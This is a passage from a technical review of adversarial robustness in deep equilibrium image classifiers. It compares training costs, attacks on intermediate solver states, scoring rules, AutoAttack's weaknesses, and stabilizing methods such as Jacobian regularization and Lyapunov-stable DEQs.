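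The survey of DEQ robustness in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (February 2026) describes no other work that trains against intermediate-state attacks. Published experiments therefore don't show whether such training would make intermediate states harder to attack, or whether the poorer gradients at those states would lead to the same failure seen with exact gradients at 8/7.

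## The cost of adversarial training and ways to reduce it

DEQs are slow to train even without attacks. According to *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, they can be 2.5 to 3 times slower than comparable explicit networks because the solver has to run for every input. Each step of a PGD attack runs the solver again and also computes a gradient.

### Layer passes and memory

With ten PGD steps and the solver capped at 8 forward and 7 backward iterations, building the perturbations for one batch takes 80 forward iterations and 70 backward ones. The weight update raises the totals to 88 and 77. Each iteration makes one pass through the layer, so one adversarial batch takes about 165 passes, compared with 15 in standard training. With both caps at 50, it can take 1,100. A backward pass takes slightly longer than a forward one. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* reports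 about 15 milliseconds for a backward pass and 12 for a forward pass in a 10-million-parameter multiscale DEQ.

Ten-step PGD multiplies training computation by eleven for explicit networks as well as DEQs, so it does not by itself increase the DEQ's disadvantage. That disadvantage grows if attacked images need more solver iterations, because an explicit network has the same number of layers for every image.

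Eleven solves need no more memory than one, because PGD carries only the perturbed image from one step to the next. Gurumurthy and colleagues measured 2.15 GB for PGD training of a small multiscale DEQ on batches of 96 CIFAR-10 images. Unrolled gradients need somewhat more memory than exact ones, because backpropagation uses the activations from each of the k extra steps, but this amount does not depend on how long the solver ran.

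### Measured training speeds

Yang and colleagues timed the training of DEQ-Large on NVIDIA 3090 GPUs but did not state how many each run used. The last column gives the time their 150-epoch training schedule would take at the measured speeds on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Training gradient | Solver caps | Images per second | Time for 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 35.4 | 2.5 days |
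| Exact | 8/7 | 28.3 | 3.1 days |
| Exact | 18/20 | 22.3 | 3.9 days |
| Exact | 30/30 | 7.6 | 11.4 days |
| Exact | 50/50 | 5.3 | 16.4 days |

The Square attack broke the model from the exact 8/7 run, so that run's speed matters little in practice. Among the runs that converged, unrolled training was 1.6 times as fast as the fastest exact run, and the longer exact runs gained no robustness from the extra time.

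The number of layer passes does not fully explain these speeds. An unrolled gradient takes eight solver iterations, five further applications of the layer and five backward steps, or 198 passes per adversarial batch. Exact gradients at 8/7 take only 165, yet unrolled training ran 25% faster. This is probably because Broyden's method does a good deal of arithmetic beyond the layer passes, and unrolling avoids the backward solve. Timings from standard training in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* fit this explanation. The forward pass took about 220 milliseconds with either gradient, but the backward pass took 291 milliseconds with the exact gradient and 88 with the unrolled one.

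The 18/20 run was also faster than expected from its caps. It allowed 2.5 times as many iterations as the 8/7 run but took only 1.3 times as long, and Yang and colleagues note that the forward solver may stop before its cap of 18. If an iteration takes the same time in every run, the 18/20 model used about 19 of its 38 iterations, the 30/30 model 56 of 60, and the 50/50 model 80 of 100. A higher cap alone would not make a solver that stops at convergence use more iterations, so the higher caps may have let training settle on layers that converge more slowly. Differences in hardware between runs could also distort these estimates.

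Jacobian-free backpropagation requires less computation than the unrolled gradient. It replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which removes the backward solve and leaves a single pass through the layer. In the same standard-training comparison, it made training 2.84 times as fast as with exact gradients, but accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.1%. Accuracy would probably fall more in adversarial training, because the gradient error would also weaken the perturbations. In the scalar layer with a = 0.9 and b = 1, this method gives a gradient of 1 instead of the correct 10.

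Some defences also require extra computation after training. For example, the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) updates the input during inference.

### Updating the state, gradient and perturbation together

PGD probably wastes much of its solving time. Each step changes the image only slightly, so the new fixed point is often close to the previous one, but the solver starts again from zero. Gurumurthy and colleagues avoid these restarts by treating the attack itself as part of the fixed-point problem. Their joint method keeps a state z, a gradient variable u and a perturbation δ, and updates all three in every iteration:

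$$\begin{aligned}
z^+ &= (1-\alpha_z)\,z + \alpha_z f(z; x+\delta),\\
u^+ &= (1-\alpha_u)\,u + \alpha_u\big(J^\top u + \nabla_z L\big),\\
\delta^+ &= \Pi\Big(\delta + \alpha_\delta \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} u\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

The derivatives are evaluated at the current state, the three α's are step sizes, and Π projects δ back into the allowed set. If z, u and δ all stop changing, z is a fixed point for the perturbed image, u equals the vector u* in the exact gradient, and no small allowed change in δ raises the loss to first order. The weight update can then reuse u instead of running its own backward solve, because the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes.

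For convergence, Gurumurthy and colleagues borrow a standard result. Collect the three variables into one vector v and write the iteration as v⁺ = v − αF(v). Suppose that F is strongly monotone, meaning that for some m > 0,

$$\big(F(v)-F(w)\big)^{\!\top}(v-w)\ \ge\ m\,\|v-w\|^2 \quad\text{for all } v, w,$$

and that F never changes by more than M times the change in v. The iteration then converges for any step size α < m/M².

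It is hard to tell whether a given network satisfies this condition. Each update depends on variables that the other updates are changing. This adds cross-terms to the joint Jacobian, and a well-behaved layer is not enough to control them. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism and say that the coupling hinders convergence.

The scalar layer shows how much the coupling can restrict the step size. Let a = 0.9 and b = 1, and suppose an attacker wants to move the state to a target t, so that L = −½(z − t)². If both solvers run to convergence before each change in the input, gradient ascent reaches the target for any step size below 0.02, and a step size of 0.01 reaches it in one step. In the joint iteration with α_z = α_u = 1, the step size must be below about 0.0016, or the three variables oscillate with growing amplitude. This happens because of delay. u reflects an earlier state, and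 that state reflects an earlier input, so the input keeps moving after it should have stopped.

This layer also fails the strong monotonicity condition, even though the joint iteration converges with a small enough step. Strong monotonicity requires each variable's own update to pull it back towards equilibrium, and here the input's update depends only on u. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Gurumurthy and colleagues found that the iteration converged reliably with small step sizes, a suitable loss and a layer whose Jacobian had eigenvalues below 1. They sped it up with Anderson acceleration, which combines several past iterates to choose the next one. The joint problem still often took 50 to 100 iterations, while an ordinary DEQ often takes 10 to 20.

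### Joint training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Gurumurthy and colleagues trained small multiscale DEQs for 10 epochs on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. They do not give a parameter count, but the models had two resolutions with 24 channels each, whereas DEQ-Large has four resolutions with 32 to 256 channels. The attacks limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to ε. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

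| Dataset | ε | Training attack | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | PGD | 99.18 | 96.53 | 95.74 |
| MNIST | 1 | Joint | 99.32 | 95.74 | 96.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | PGD | 54.91 | 37.40 | 36.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Joint | 55.54 | 37.31 | 37.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | PGD | 68.48 | 51.77 | 50.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Joint | 67.79 | 51.39 | 51.25 |

The two training methods gave nearly equal results. At ε = 1, each model did slightly better against the attack used in its own training, so testing a model only against that attack would have overstated its robustness a little.

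The claimed threefold speedup is for attacking one MNIST image, which took 4,360 milliseconds with 20 PGD steps and 1,401 with 80 joint iterations. The speedup over a whole training run was smaller, at about 2.5-fold on MNIST and a little over twofold on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, joint training took 9 to 10 hours on three RTX 2080 Ti graphics processors, and PGD training took 20 to 21. The joint method used about as much memory as PGD (2.19 GB compared with 2.15 GB), but it can use more in other settings because Anderson acceleration stores past iterates. In the image-generation experiments, which stored twice as many iterates, the joint method used 17.45 GB and separate optimization used 7.47 GB.

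The speedup also depends on how many layer passes the PGD baseline takes. With solver caps of 18/20, 20 PGD steps can take 760 passes, while 80 joint iterations take about 160. But the ten-step attack that Yang and colleagues later used in training takes 150 passes with exact gradients at caps of 8/7, or 180 with unrolled gradients. The joint method would save little or nothing against that baseline. It also could not easily use fewer iterations, because Gurumurthy and colleagues warn that stopping the joint iteration early during adversarial training would significantly reduce robustness.

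### Was the attack strong enough?

The evaluation was not thorough by later standards. Gurumurthy and colleagues tested their models only with PGD and the joint attack, which rely on the same formula for the gradient at a fixed point. Both attacks could therefore have failed if the solver had stopped too far from one. The team did not use AutoAttack, which had appeared the year before and includes the gradient-free Square attack, and did not attack intermediate states. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore loose upper bounds.

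The paper's results show that PGD could miss adversarial examples. On the MNIST model trained without attacks, accuracy was 80.1% under PGD but 65.9% under the joint attack. The gap was at most 1.6 points on the adversarially trained models, which is more reassuring, but the two attacks are related and could both be weak.

Another weakness of the joint attack is that, after the last iteration, it keeps the iterate with the best value of the attacker's objective for each image, even if z has not settled. The loss at an unsettled z may differ from the loss the model would have if it solved for the perturbed image from the beginning, so a perturbation that looks harmful during the joint iteration could turn out to be harmless.

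The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that joint training took less than half as long as PGD training and produced a model that performed similarly under the same two attacks. It does not establish how robust either model was.

### Reversible DEQs

The reversible DEQ of McCallum and colleagues changes the solver so that backpropagation can retrace its steps. It keeps two copies of the state, w and z, both starting at zero, and updates them in turn:

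$$w_{n+1} = (1-\beta)w_n + \beta f(z_n; x), \qquad z_{n+1} = (1-\beta)z_n + \beta f(w_{n+1}; x).$$

Simple algebra recovers the earlier pair from the later one:

$$z_n = \frac{z_{n+1} - \beta f(w_{n+1}; x)}{1-\beta}, \qquad w_n = \frac{w_{n+1} - \beta f(z_n; x)}{1-\beta}.$$

The backward pass rebuilds each pair this way, backpropagates through that step and then discards the pair, so memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. McCallum and colleagues call the gradient exact, meaning that it is the gradient of the finite computation that produced the output. Apart from rounding error, it is correct even if the solver has not reached a fixed point.

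Each reversed step divides by 1 − β, which amplifies rounding errors. With β = 0.8, the value used for CIFAR-10, an existing error grows by a factor of five at each step, or 625 over four steps. McCallum and colleagues therefore perform the solver's additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision.

The solver does not converge especially fast. If the layer multiplies the distance between any two states by at most k < 1, each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the fixed point by |1 − β| + βk. Ordinary damped iteration has the same rate per step, but each reversible step evaluates the layer twice. With k = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the bound after four steps and eight evaluations is still 72% of the starting distance. The saving comes from training well without getting close to the fixed point.

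On CIFAR-10, a reversible DEQ with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% accuracy using eight evaluations at each resolution. The original multiscale DEQ of that size reached 93.8% with 15 evaluations, and a version with a Jacobian penalty reached 93.1% with six. Part of the improvement may come from the architecture, since the reversible model solves a separate fixed-point problem at each resolution and connects them with ordinary downsampling layers. In language modelling, where the architectures were closer, the reversible model reached a perplexity of 23.4 with eight evaluations, while the original DEQ reached 24.0 with 30.

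McCallum and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and no one appears to have published an adversarially trained reversible DEQ since. The main potential benefit is that the gradient would stay correct after a short solver run, where exact training at 8/7 failed. A speedup looks less likely. With eight evaluations per solve, each batch of ten-step PGD training would need 88 evaluations to run the model, 88 to rebuild its states and 88 backward passes. That total of 264 exceeds the 198 for unrolled training at 8/7, although the layers differ in size and the reversible solver avoids the overhead of Broyden's method.

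## Measuring robustness when a model has intermediate states

Every state that a DEQ's solver passes through has the same shape as the final state, so the classifier can make a prediction from any of them. An explicit network such as ResNet-18 doesn't easily allow this, because its layers produce outputs of different shapes. When Yang and colleagues made predictions from the intermediate states of adversarially trained DEQs, some of these states looked much more robust than the final one. On DEQ-Large, that advantage disappeared once the attacks also used gradients from intermediate states.

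### What a final-state attack misses

A final-state attack changes the image to raise the loss at the solver's last state, and a change that does great damage after eight iterations may do little after three.

Consider again the two-component layer with a = 0.5 and a = 0.9, where raising one pixel value raises the first component's input by 1 and lowers the second's by 0.4. If the model applies the layer repeatedly from zero, and the loss rises equally with both components, the gradient for that pixel at state n is

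$$2\,(1-0.5^n) - 4\,(1-0.9^n).$$

This is 0.67 at state 3 and −2 at the fixed point. PGD on the final state therefore lowers the pixel value, which reduces the loss at state 3. A classifier that used state 3 would look robust to this attack because the attack moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy at every state under 10-step final-state PGD. With the unrolled gradient, the best intermediate state was more accurate than the final one in every adversarially trained DEQ they tested, including DEQ-XL. The table gives accuracy under attack for DEQ-Large, in per cent.

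| Training gradient | Solver caps | Final state | Best intermediate state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8/7 | 37.07 | 53.09 | 16.0 |
| Exact | 18/20 | 40.00 | 51.07 | 11.1 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 37.12 | 62.74 | 25.6 |
| Exact | 50/50 | 36.70 | 73.93 | 37.2 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 42.67 | 51.90 | 9.2 |

The solver failed to converge in the exact 8/7 model, but the other four models show the same gap, so failed convergence cannot be the general cause. Among the exact-trained models that converged, those with higher solver caps had larger gaps.

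Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra robustness of the intermediate states. One is gradient obfuscation: the attack has no gradient for these states, so it doesn't really attack them. The other is that the perturbation distorts the state a little more at each iteration, so earlier states are less distorted. The extra robustness would be real if the second explanation were the main one, but not if the first were. Attacking the intermediate states with their own gradients is a way to find out.

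### Early-state readout and state averaging

Yang and colleagues used this observation to design two defences that need no retraining. One, early-state readout, stops the solver at a chosen state and classifies from it. They chose the state with the highest accuracy under final-state PGD on a development set and used it for all test images. For the unrolled-trained DEQ-Large, this was state 3.

State averaging runs the solver to its last iteration and classifies from the mean of the states,

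$$\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n.$$

State averaging only requires the model to keep a running sum, and Yang and colleagues measured the same memory use, 3.77 GB, for early-state readout, state averaging and ordinary classification from the final state. Neither defence reduced clean accuracy on this model, which was 78.03% at the final state, 79.57% with early-state readout and 79.67% with state averaging.

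The way they chose the early state is questionable, because it favours the state against which the final-state attack is least effective. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) warns that testing a model only with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness. Here, final-state PGD was used to generate the training examples, select the checkpoint and select the readout. On the normally trained DEQ-Large, the same procedure picked state 1, which gained two points of accuracy under attack but lost more than half the model's clean accuracy.

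### Attacking the intermediate states

Yang and colleagues estimated gradients at intermediate states in two ways. The first updates an estimate of u at every iteration of the forward solver, using the current state in place of the fixed point and reusing the solver's estimate of the inverse Jacobian. This gives each state an approximate gradient without a separate backward solve for u* at the fixed point.

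The second method is the unrolled gradient, started from an intermediate state instead of the last one. With either method, an attacker can use the gradient from one state or average the gradients from all of them.

Both methods are approximations. Unrolling from state 3 ignores how the image affected state 3, and it measures the loss at a later state. This may be why the strongest attack on state 3 came from unrolling state 1 by a single undamped step. The first method's gradients matched the states better, since the gradient computed from a given state always reduced that state's accuracy more than the method's other gradients did.

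A more direct attack on state 3 would backpropagate through the solver's first three iterations. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access to the model does not need to save memory, but they report no attack of this kind.

The next table gives PGD results for the unrolled-trained DEQ-Large, using gradients from the second method. The first method's attacks were weaker than the strongest attack in each row.

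| State used for classification | Clean | Final-state attack | Intermediate-state attack | Averaged-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 78.03 | 42.67 | 62.24 | 51.52 |
| Early (state 3) | 79.57 | 51.90 | 29.38 | 34.20 |
| Average of all states | 79.67 | 49.02 | 55.10 | 47.12 |

Early-state readout had 51.90% accuracy under the final-state attack and 29.38% under the intermediate-state attack. AutoAttack, using the same kind of intermediate gradient, lowered accuracy to 25.41%. Accuracy fell even more for the exact-trained 50/50 model, from 73.93% to 12.44%. In both models, the early state was easier to attack than the final one, so its apparent advantage came from obfuscation.

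The result for DEQ-XL is less clear. Its early-state readout had 52.08% accuracy under final-state PGD and 48.88% under the strongest PGD attack, nearly the same as the 48.58% for its final state. The early state of the larger model may be harder to attack, or the gradient estimates may have been worse for it.

An intermediate-state attack can also be less effective against the final state. When DEQ-Large classified from its final state, its accuracy was 62.24% under the intermediate-state attack, about 20 points higher than under the final-state attack. The apparent robustness of intermediate states therefore doesn't show that final-state PGD overestimates the robustness of a DEQ's ordinary output. It is misleading mainly when someone classifies from those states.

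### The scoring rule

To summarize results like these in one number, Yang and colleagues take the lowest accuracy over all attacks for each readout, meaning each way of choosing the state to classify from. They then keep the best readout:

$$\text{score} = \max_{r}\ \min_{a}\ \mathrm{acc}(r, a),$$

where r is the readout and a is the attack. For DEQ-Large under PGD, the lowest accuracies are 42.67% for the final state, 29.38% for the early state and 47.12% for state averaging, so the score is 47.12%.

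The defender has to commit to a readout before the attacker responds, so the minimum over attacks comes before the maximum over readouts. Reversing the order would give 51.52%, which would describe a defender who could change the readout after seeing the attack.

The rule does not account for clean accuracy. For the normally trained DEQ-Large, it selects the early-state readout, which has 1.31% robust accuracy and 38.81% clean accuracy, over the final state, which has 0% robust accuracy and 92.53% clean accuracy. The omission matters little for the adversarially trained DEQ-Large, whose clean accuracy is similar for all three readouts.

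A more serious concern is that the attacks did not test the three readouts equally. Yang and colleagues selected the intermediate-state attack that did the most damage to early-state readout and used it on the other two as well. They also tested state averaging with an attack designed for it, based on averaged gradients, but never with an intermediate-state attack chosen to defeat it. Keeping the best readout tends to favor the one tested least, so the 47.12% could be too high for this reason alone.

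### The search over 144 attack settings

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues searched for strong attacks much more systematically. They used the unrolling method, which had given the stronger attacks, and varied the starting state (1 to 8), the number of unrolled steps (1 to 9) and the damping factor (0.5 or 1). They reported the lowest accuracy across the resulting 144 PGD attacks. They also always classified from the second-to-last state, instead of choosing the early state by its apparent robustness as they had before.

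The wider search changed some of the earlier conclusions. In the 2022 experiments, an undamped step had given the strongest attack on state 3. On the most robust model in the 2023 paper, however, damped attacks were consistently stronger than undamped ones. The best undamped attack left 59.14% accuracy, while the best damped attack, with five steps from state 3, left 55.18%. An evaluation that used only undamped steps would have overstated the model's robustness by about four percentage points.

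Intermediate-state attacks also had a much smaller advantage over final-state attacks than before. For the PGD adversarial training baseline, the advantage was only 1.1 points, compared with 22.5 points for early-state readout in the 2022 model. The new readout probably explains much of the change, because the second-to-last state is only one solver iteration from the end, so a final-state gradient is likely to be fairly accurate there.

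### When AutoAttack is weaker than PGD

AutoAttack should normally lower accuracy more than 10-step PGD, partly because each run of its gradient-based attacks takes 100 iterations. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested it on 49 models and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

For the 2022 DEQ-Large, however, AutoAttack was weaker than PGD in 14 of the 18 combinations that Yang and colleagues tested, which paired each of the three readouts with six choices of gradient. The largest gaps were for early-state readout. One averaged-gradient attack left 34.20% accuracy with PGD and 49.74% with AutoAttack. An attack using the first method's gradients left 39.19% with PGD and 55.47% with AutoAttack.

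Their explanation is that AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives. It finds images that fool the attacked state but are less likely to fool the model when it classifies from another state. The gradients are also inaccurate. AutoAttack's design could add to the problem. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes AutoAttack as four attacks run in sequence, each trying only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If the implementation counted success at the attacked state, AutoAttack would stop working on an image once it fooled that state, even if the readout still classified the image correctly, whereas PGD would continue for all ten steps.

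The exceptions fit this explanation. When the model classified from the final state and the attack used the unrolled gradient at that state, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about five points more than PGD did. AutoAttack also lowered accuracy more than PGD did for the strongest intermediate-state attack on early-state readout. In both cases, the gradient was comparatively well suited to the readout.

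The 2023 results support this. Yang and colleagues trained four DEQs and tested each with and without a defence that updates the input during inference. In all eight cases, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 0.1 to 5.4 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to AutoAttack's wider search finding better gradients. This makes the 2022 AutoAttack results for state averaging less convincing. Accuracy there was higher under AutoAttack (48.37%) than under PGD (47.12%), probably because AutoAttack's gradients were poorly matched to the readout.

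However, the 2023 search did not fully solve the problem, because Yang and colleagues used PGD to choose the settings for the stronger attacks. They ran one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD at seven of the settings where ordinary PGD did the most damage. This attack left 53.29% accuracy when it unrolled five steps from state 3 but 56.75% when it unrolled four, even though ordinary PGD gave nearly the same result for both. At three of the seven settings, it was weaker than ordinary PGD. AutoAttack could therefore have done more damage at a setting that PGD ranked lower. The Square attack left about 67% accuracy on 1,000 test images, which at least gives no sign that the gradients were useless.

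Croce and colleagues exclude models with an optimization loop in the forward pass from their public leaderboard, because backpropagating through the loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and these models usually need attacks designed specifically for them. A DEQ's solver finds a root instead of minimizing a loss, but it makes standard evaluation difficult for much the same reasons.

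### The lowest average and the worst case for each image

Even with well-matched gradients, the scoring rule can overstate robustness because it compares attacks by their average accuracy. An attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Let c_a(x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\, c_a(x)\ \le\ \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, c_a(x).$$

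The scoring rule uses the quantity on the right for each readout. Carlini and colleagues recommend the quantity on the left, which counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 clean images. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 50, and attack B fools it on images 51 to 100. The lowest average accuracy under either attack is 50%, but the robust accuracy is 0% because the model misclassifies every image under one attack or the other. If B had instead fooled the model on the same 50 images as A, the robust accuracy under these two attacks would be 50%. The average accuracies are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't determine the robust accuracy from them.

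The difference is usually much smaller in practice. In *Reliable evaluation*, the best single attack of four left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.28% accuracy, and counting an image as correct only if it withstood all four attacks gave 44.04%. The largest difference for any CIFAR-10 model in the main comparison was about two points, from 29.10% to 26.93%, for a model against which one of the PGD attacks had performed very badly.

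The difference could be larger for DEQs, because attacks on different states may fool the model on different images. For the most robust 2023 model, the best damped attack from each of the eight starting states left between 55.18% and 55.68% accuracy. Yang and colleagues reported 55.18% as the model's accuracy under PGD, but its robust accuracy would be lower if the other attacks succeeded on any images where the strongest one failed. AutoAttack combines the successes of its own four attacks, but not with those of the 144 PGD attacks. Yang and colleagues could have combined them all without running new attacks, by recording the images on which each attack succeeded.

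## Penalties and constraints that stabilize the fixed point

Exact-gradient adversarial training at 8/7 failed because the solver never came close to a fixed point. Researchers have tried to prevent such failures by changing the layer so that its fixed point is easier to reach or certain to exist. Some of these changes come with proofs, but a proof that the state returns to equilibrium after a disturbance doesn't limit what an attacker can do by changing the image.

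### Jacobian regularization

Bai and colleagues proposed Jacobian regularization to make DEQs faster and more stable, and did not test it against attacks. It adds one term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \gamma\,\frac{\|v^\top J\|_2^2}{d}, \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0, I_d).$$

J is the layer's Jacobian ∂f/∂z at the state the solver returns, d is the number of values in the state, v is a random vector, and γ is the penalty's weight.

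The spectral radius of J governs whether the forward and backward passes converge, but it takes too long to compute. Bai and colleagues instead penalize the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of J's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. The entries of the random vector v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value of ‖vᵀJ‖² is exactly the sum of J's squared entries, and J never has to be written out. A single random sample is enough in practice, since averaging over a large batch reduces the noise. Computing the penalty takes about as long as one more backward iteration and raises training memory by roughly 30%.

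A small penalty doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose the state has a million values. If J is 0.5 times the identity matrix, repeatedly applying the layer converges quickly and the penalty is 0.25. If J instead has a single entry of 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the iteration diverges, but the penalty is only 0.01.

On real tasks, the penalty greatly reduced the number of solver iterations at a small cost in performance:

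| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% in 17 iterations | 93.1% in 6 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 77.5% in 30 | 76.8% in 15 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 in 30 | 24.9 in 12 |

Stopping the unpenalized CIFAR-10 model after six iterations reduced its accuracy to 89.1%, so the penalty recovered most of the accuracy that early stopping would have lost. The penalty weight γ needs some care, since accuracy with six iterations was 92.9% at γ = 0.1, 93.1% at 0.6 and 92.7% at 1.2. Bai and colleagues explain that the classification loss on CIFAR-10 falls almost to zero late in training, so a heavily weighted penalty dominates. They also say that the penalty alleviates the growing instability but does not fundamentally solve it.

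One of their smaller experiments shows why the penalty need not improve robustness. They fitted a DEQ with 200 parameters to a curve, using γ = 0, 2 and 4. All three models learned almost the same output for every input, but the penalized ones converged much faster. Models with identical outputs have identical adversarial examples, regardless of how quickly the solver converges.

The scalar layer f(z; x) = az + bx behaves the same way. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the fixed point is 10x. With a = 0 and b = 10, it is also 10x, and the solver reaches it in one step. The penalty applies only to a, so it favours the second layer, and training can compensate for a smaller a by increasing b.

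CIFAR-10 results provide more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues used final-state PGD to reduce the accuracy of a normally trained DEQ-Large to 0%. That model was trained using Bai and colleagues' recipe for Jacobian regularization.

### The penalty in adversarial training

Yang and colleagues also used the penalty in adversarial training, where it was more likely to help indirectly by keeping the gradients accurate. However, no penalty weight from 0.4 to 3.2 restored convergence in the exact-trained 8/7 model.

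This may be because the penalty applies at whatever state the solver returns. If that state is far from a fixed point, restraining the Jacobian there may not make a fixed point easier to reach. The penalty also can't correct the exact-gradient part of the weight update, which is wrong at such a state. Giving the solver more iterations addresses both problems, and the 18/20 model converged with a penalty weight of only 0.4.

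The penalty appears to be more useful with unrolled gradients, where the solver already converges. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, raising the weight from 0.4 to 2.0 helped PGD adversarial training but barely changed the results with TRADES. A larger weight may suit adversarial training because the classification loss stays well above zero, so the penalty is less likely to dominate. TRADES already penalizes changes in the prediction, so the Jacobian penalty might add less there. The comparison doesn't test either explanation.

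### A Lyapunov module for DEQs

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, tried to build stability into the model with a tool from control theory. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a state that starts close enough to it stays as close as required. It is exponentially stable if the state also returns to it at an exponential rate. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. One example is the energy of a damped pendulum, which falls until the pendulum hangs still.

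The LyaDEQ model is quite different from the multiscale DEQs that Yang and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-10, an explicit ResNet-20 first reduces the image to 64 numbers. A small fully connected DEQ takes these numbers as input, and its output passes through a Lyapunov module and then an orthogonal layer.

The module treats F(z) = f(z; x) − z as the velocity of the state. It requires V to shrink at a rate of at least c, which means ∇VᵀF ≤ −cV. If F already satisfies this condition, the module leaves it alone. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of F's component along ∇V:

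$$\hat F = F - \nabla V\,\frac{\nabla V^\top F + cV}{\|\nabla V\|^2}.$$

The model learns V during training, in the form

$$V(z) = \sigma\big(g(z)-g(0)\big) + \|z\|^2,$$

where g is a small convex neural network and σ is a function that is never negative and equals zero at zero.

With this choice of V, the published construction proves stability only for z = 0, not for the fixed point that represents the image. V is zero only at z = 0, so the condition makes the state move towards zero, whatever the image. An image's fixed point is normally somewhere else. At that point F = 0, which violates the condition, so the module replaces it with a nonzero velocity. For example, if the state is a single number with V = z², c = 1 and a fixed point at 10, the formula gives a velocity of −5 there, so 10 is no longer an equilibrium.

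Centring V on the image's fixed point would correct this, but it wouldn't guarantee robustness to adversarial examples. The stability theorem applies when the starting state changes but the dynamics stay the same, whereas an adversarial image changes the dynamics. Chu and colleagues argue that the attacked image's fixed point stays within the stable neighbourhood of the original one, but they don't show how small the perturbation must be to guarantee this.

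The orthogonal layer is meant to separate the fixed points of different classes, which might otherwise lie close together and make each stable neighbourhood small. If the constraint applies to the layer's weights, as is usual, the layer can't move two points farther apart, because an orthogonal matrix preserves distances. Any benefit would then have to come from its effect on what the earlier layers learn.

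### LyaDEQ's results

Chu and colleagues tested LyaDEQ on four image datasets with PGD and I-FGSM, a nearly identical attack that starts from the clean image instead of a random point near it. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for models trained without adversarial examples. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. IBP-MonDEQ is a restricted DEQ that Wei and Kolter designed for certification.

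| Dataset | Ordinary DEQ | IBP-MonDEQ | LyaDEQ without orthogonal layer | LyaDEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.23 | 94.57 | 23.23 | 50.35 |
| SVHN | 51.22 | 52.04 | 65.60 | 70.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.12 | 23.58 | 46.12 | 43.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.10 | 7.04 | 18.18 | 19.55 |

LyaDEQ's gain on CIFAR-10 is large and comes with no loss of clean accuracy (87.87%, against 87.71% for the ordinary DEQ). The orthogonal layer helped a lot on MNIST but slightly reduced PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10.

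Combining LyaDEQ with adversarial training gave even higher accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model trained with PGD had 60.23% accuracy under PGD, and the model trained with TRADES had 48.33%. A third model, trained on images from which other researchers had removed easily attacked features, had 51.63%. Chu and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained DEQ without the Lyapunov module, so these results don't show how much the module contributed.

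The attacks were probably too weak to show that the 60.23% is a large improvement over the 47.12% that Yang and colleagues reported for DEQ-Large. The next table shows how accuracy under PGD changed with the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10. The attack used a step size of 1/255, with two steps at the smallest limit and ten at the largest.

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
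| Ordinary DEQ | 33.37 | 22.87 | 16.81 | 11.12 |
| LyaDEQ | 45.04 | 44.81 | 44.50 | 43.96 |
| LyaDEQ with PGD training | 60.43 | 60.42 | 60.41 | 60.23 |
| LyaDEQ with TRADES | 48.48 | 48.39 | 48.35 | 48.33 |

Two small attack steps made LyaDEQ misclassify about half the images it had classified correctly. Adding eight steps and quadrupling the perturbation limit caused almost no further errors. Chu and colleagues conclude that the model is insensitive to perturbation size. A more likely explanation is gradient obfuscation, in which the attack receives little useful gradient after its first steps. The ordinary DEQ shows the same plateau on MNIST, where its accuracy falls only from 45.98% to 45.23%, so part of the problem may lie in how they ran the attack.

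Other results also suggest that the attacks were weak. The TRADES version had 72.42% accuracy under I-FGSM but 48.33% under PGD, though the two attacks differ mainly in where they start. With a sound gradient, the starting point would seldom matter that much. Three conventional convolutional networks, apparently trained without adversarial examples, also kept 35% to 37% accuracy under the same PGD attack. Ten-step PGD with the same perturbation limit and steps twice as large had reduced a normally trained DEQ-Large to 0%.

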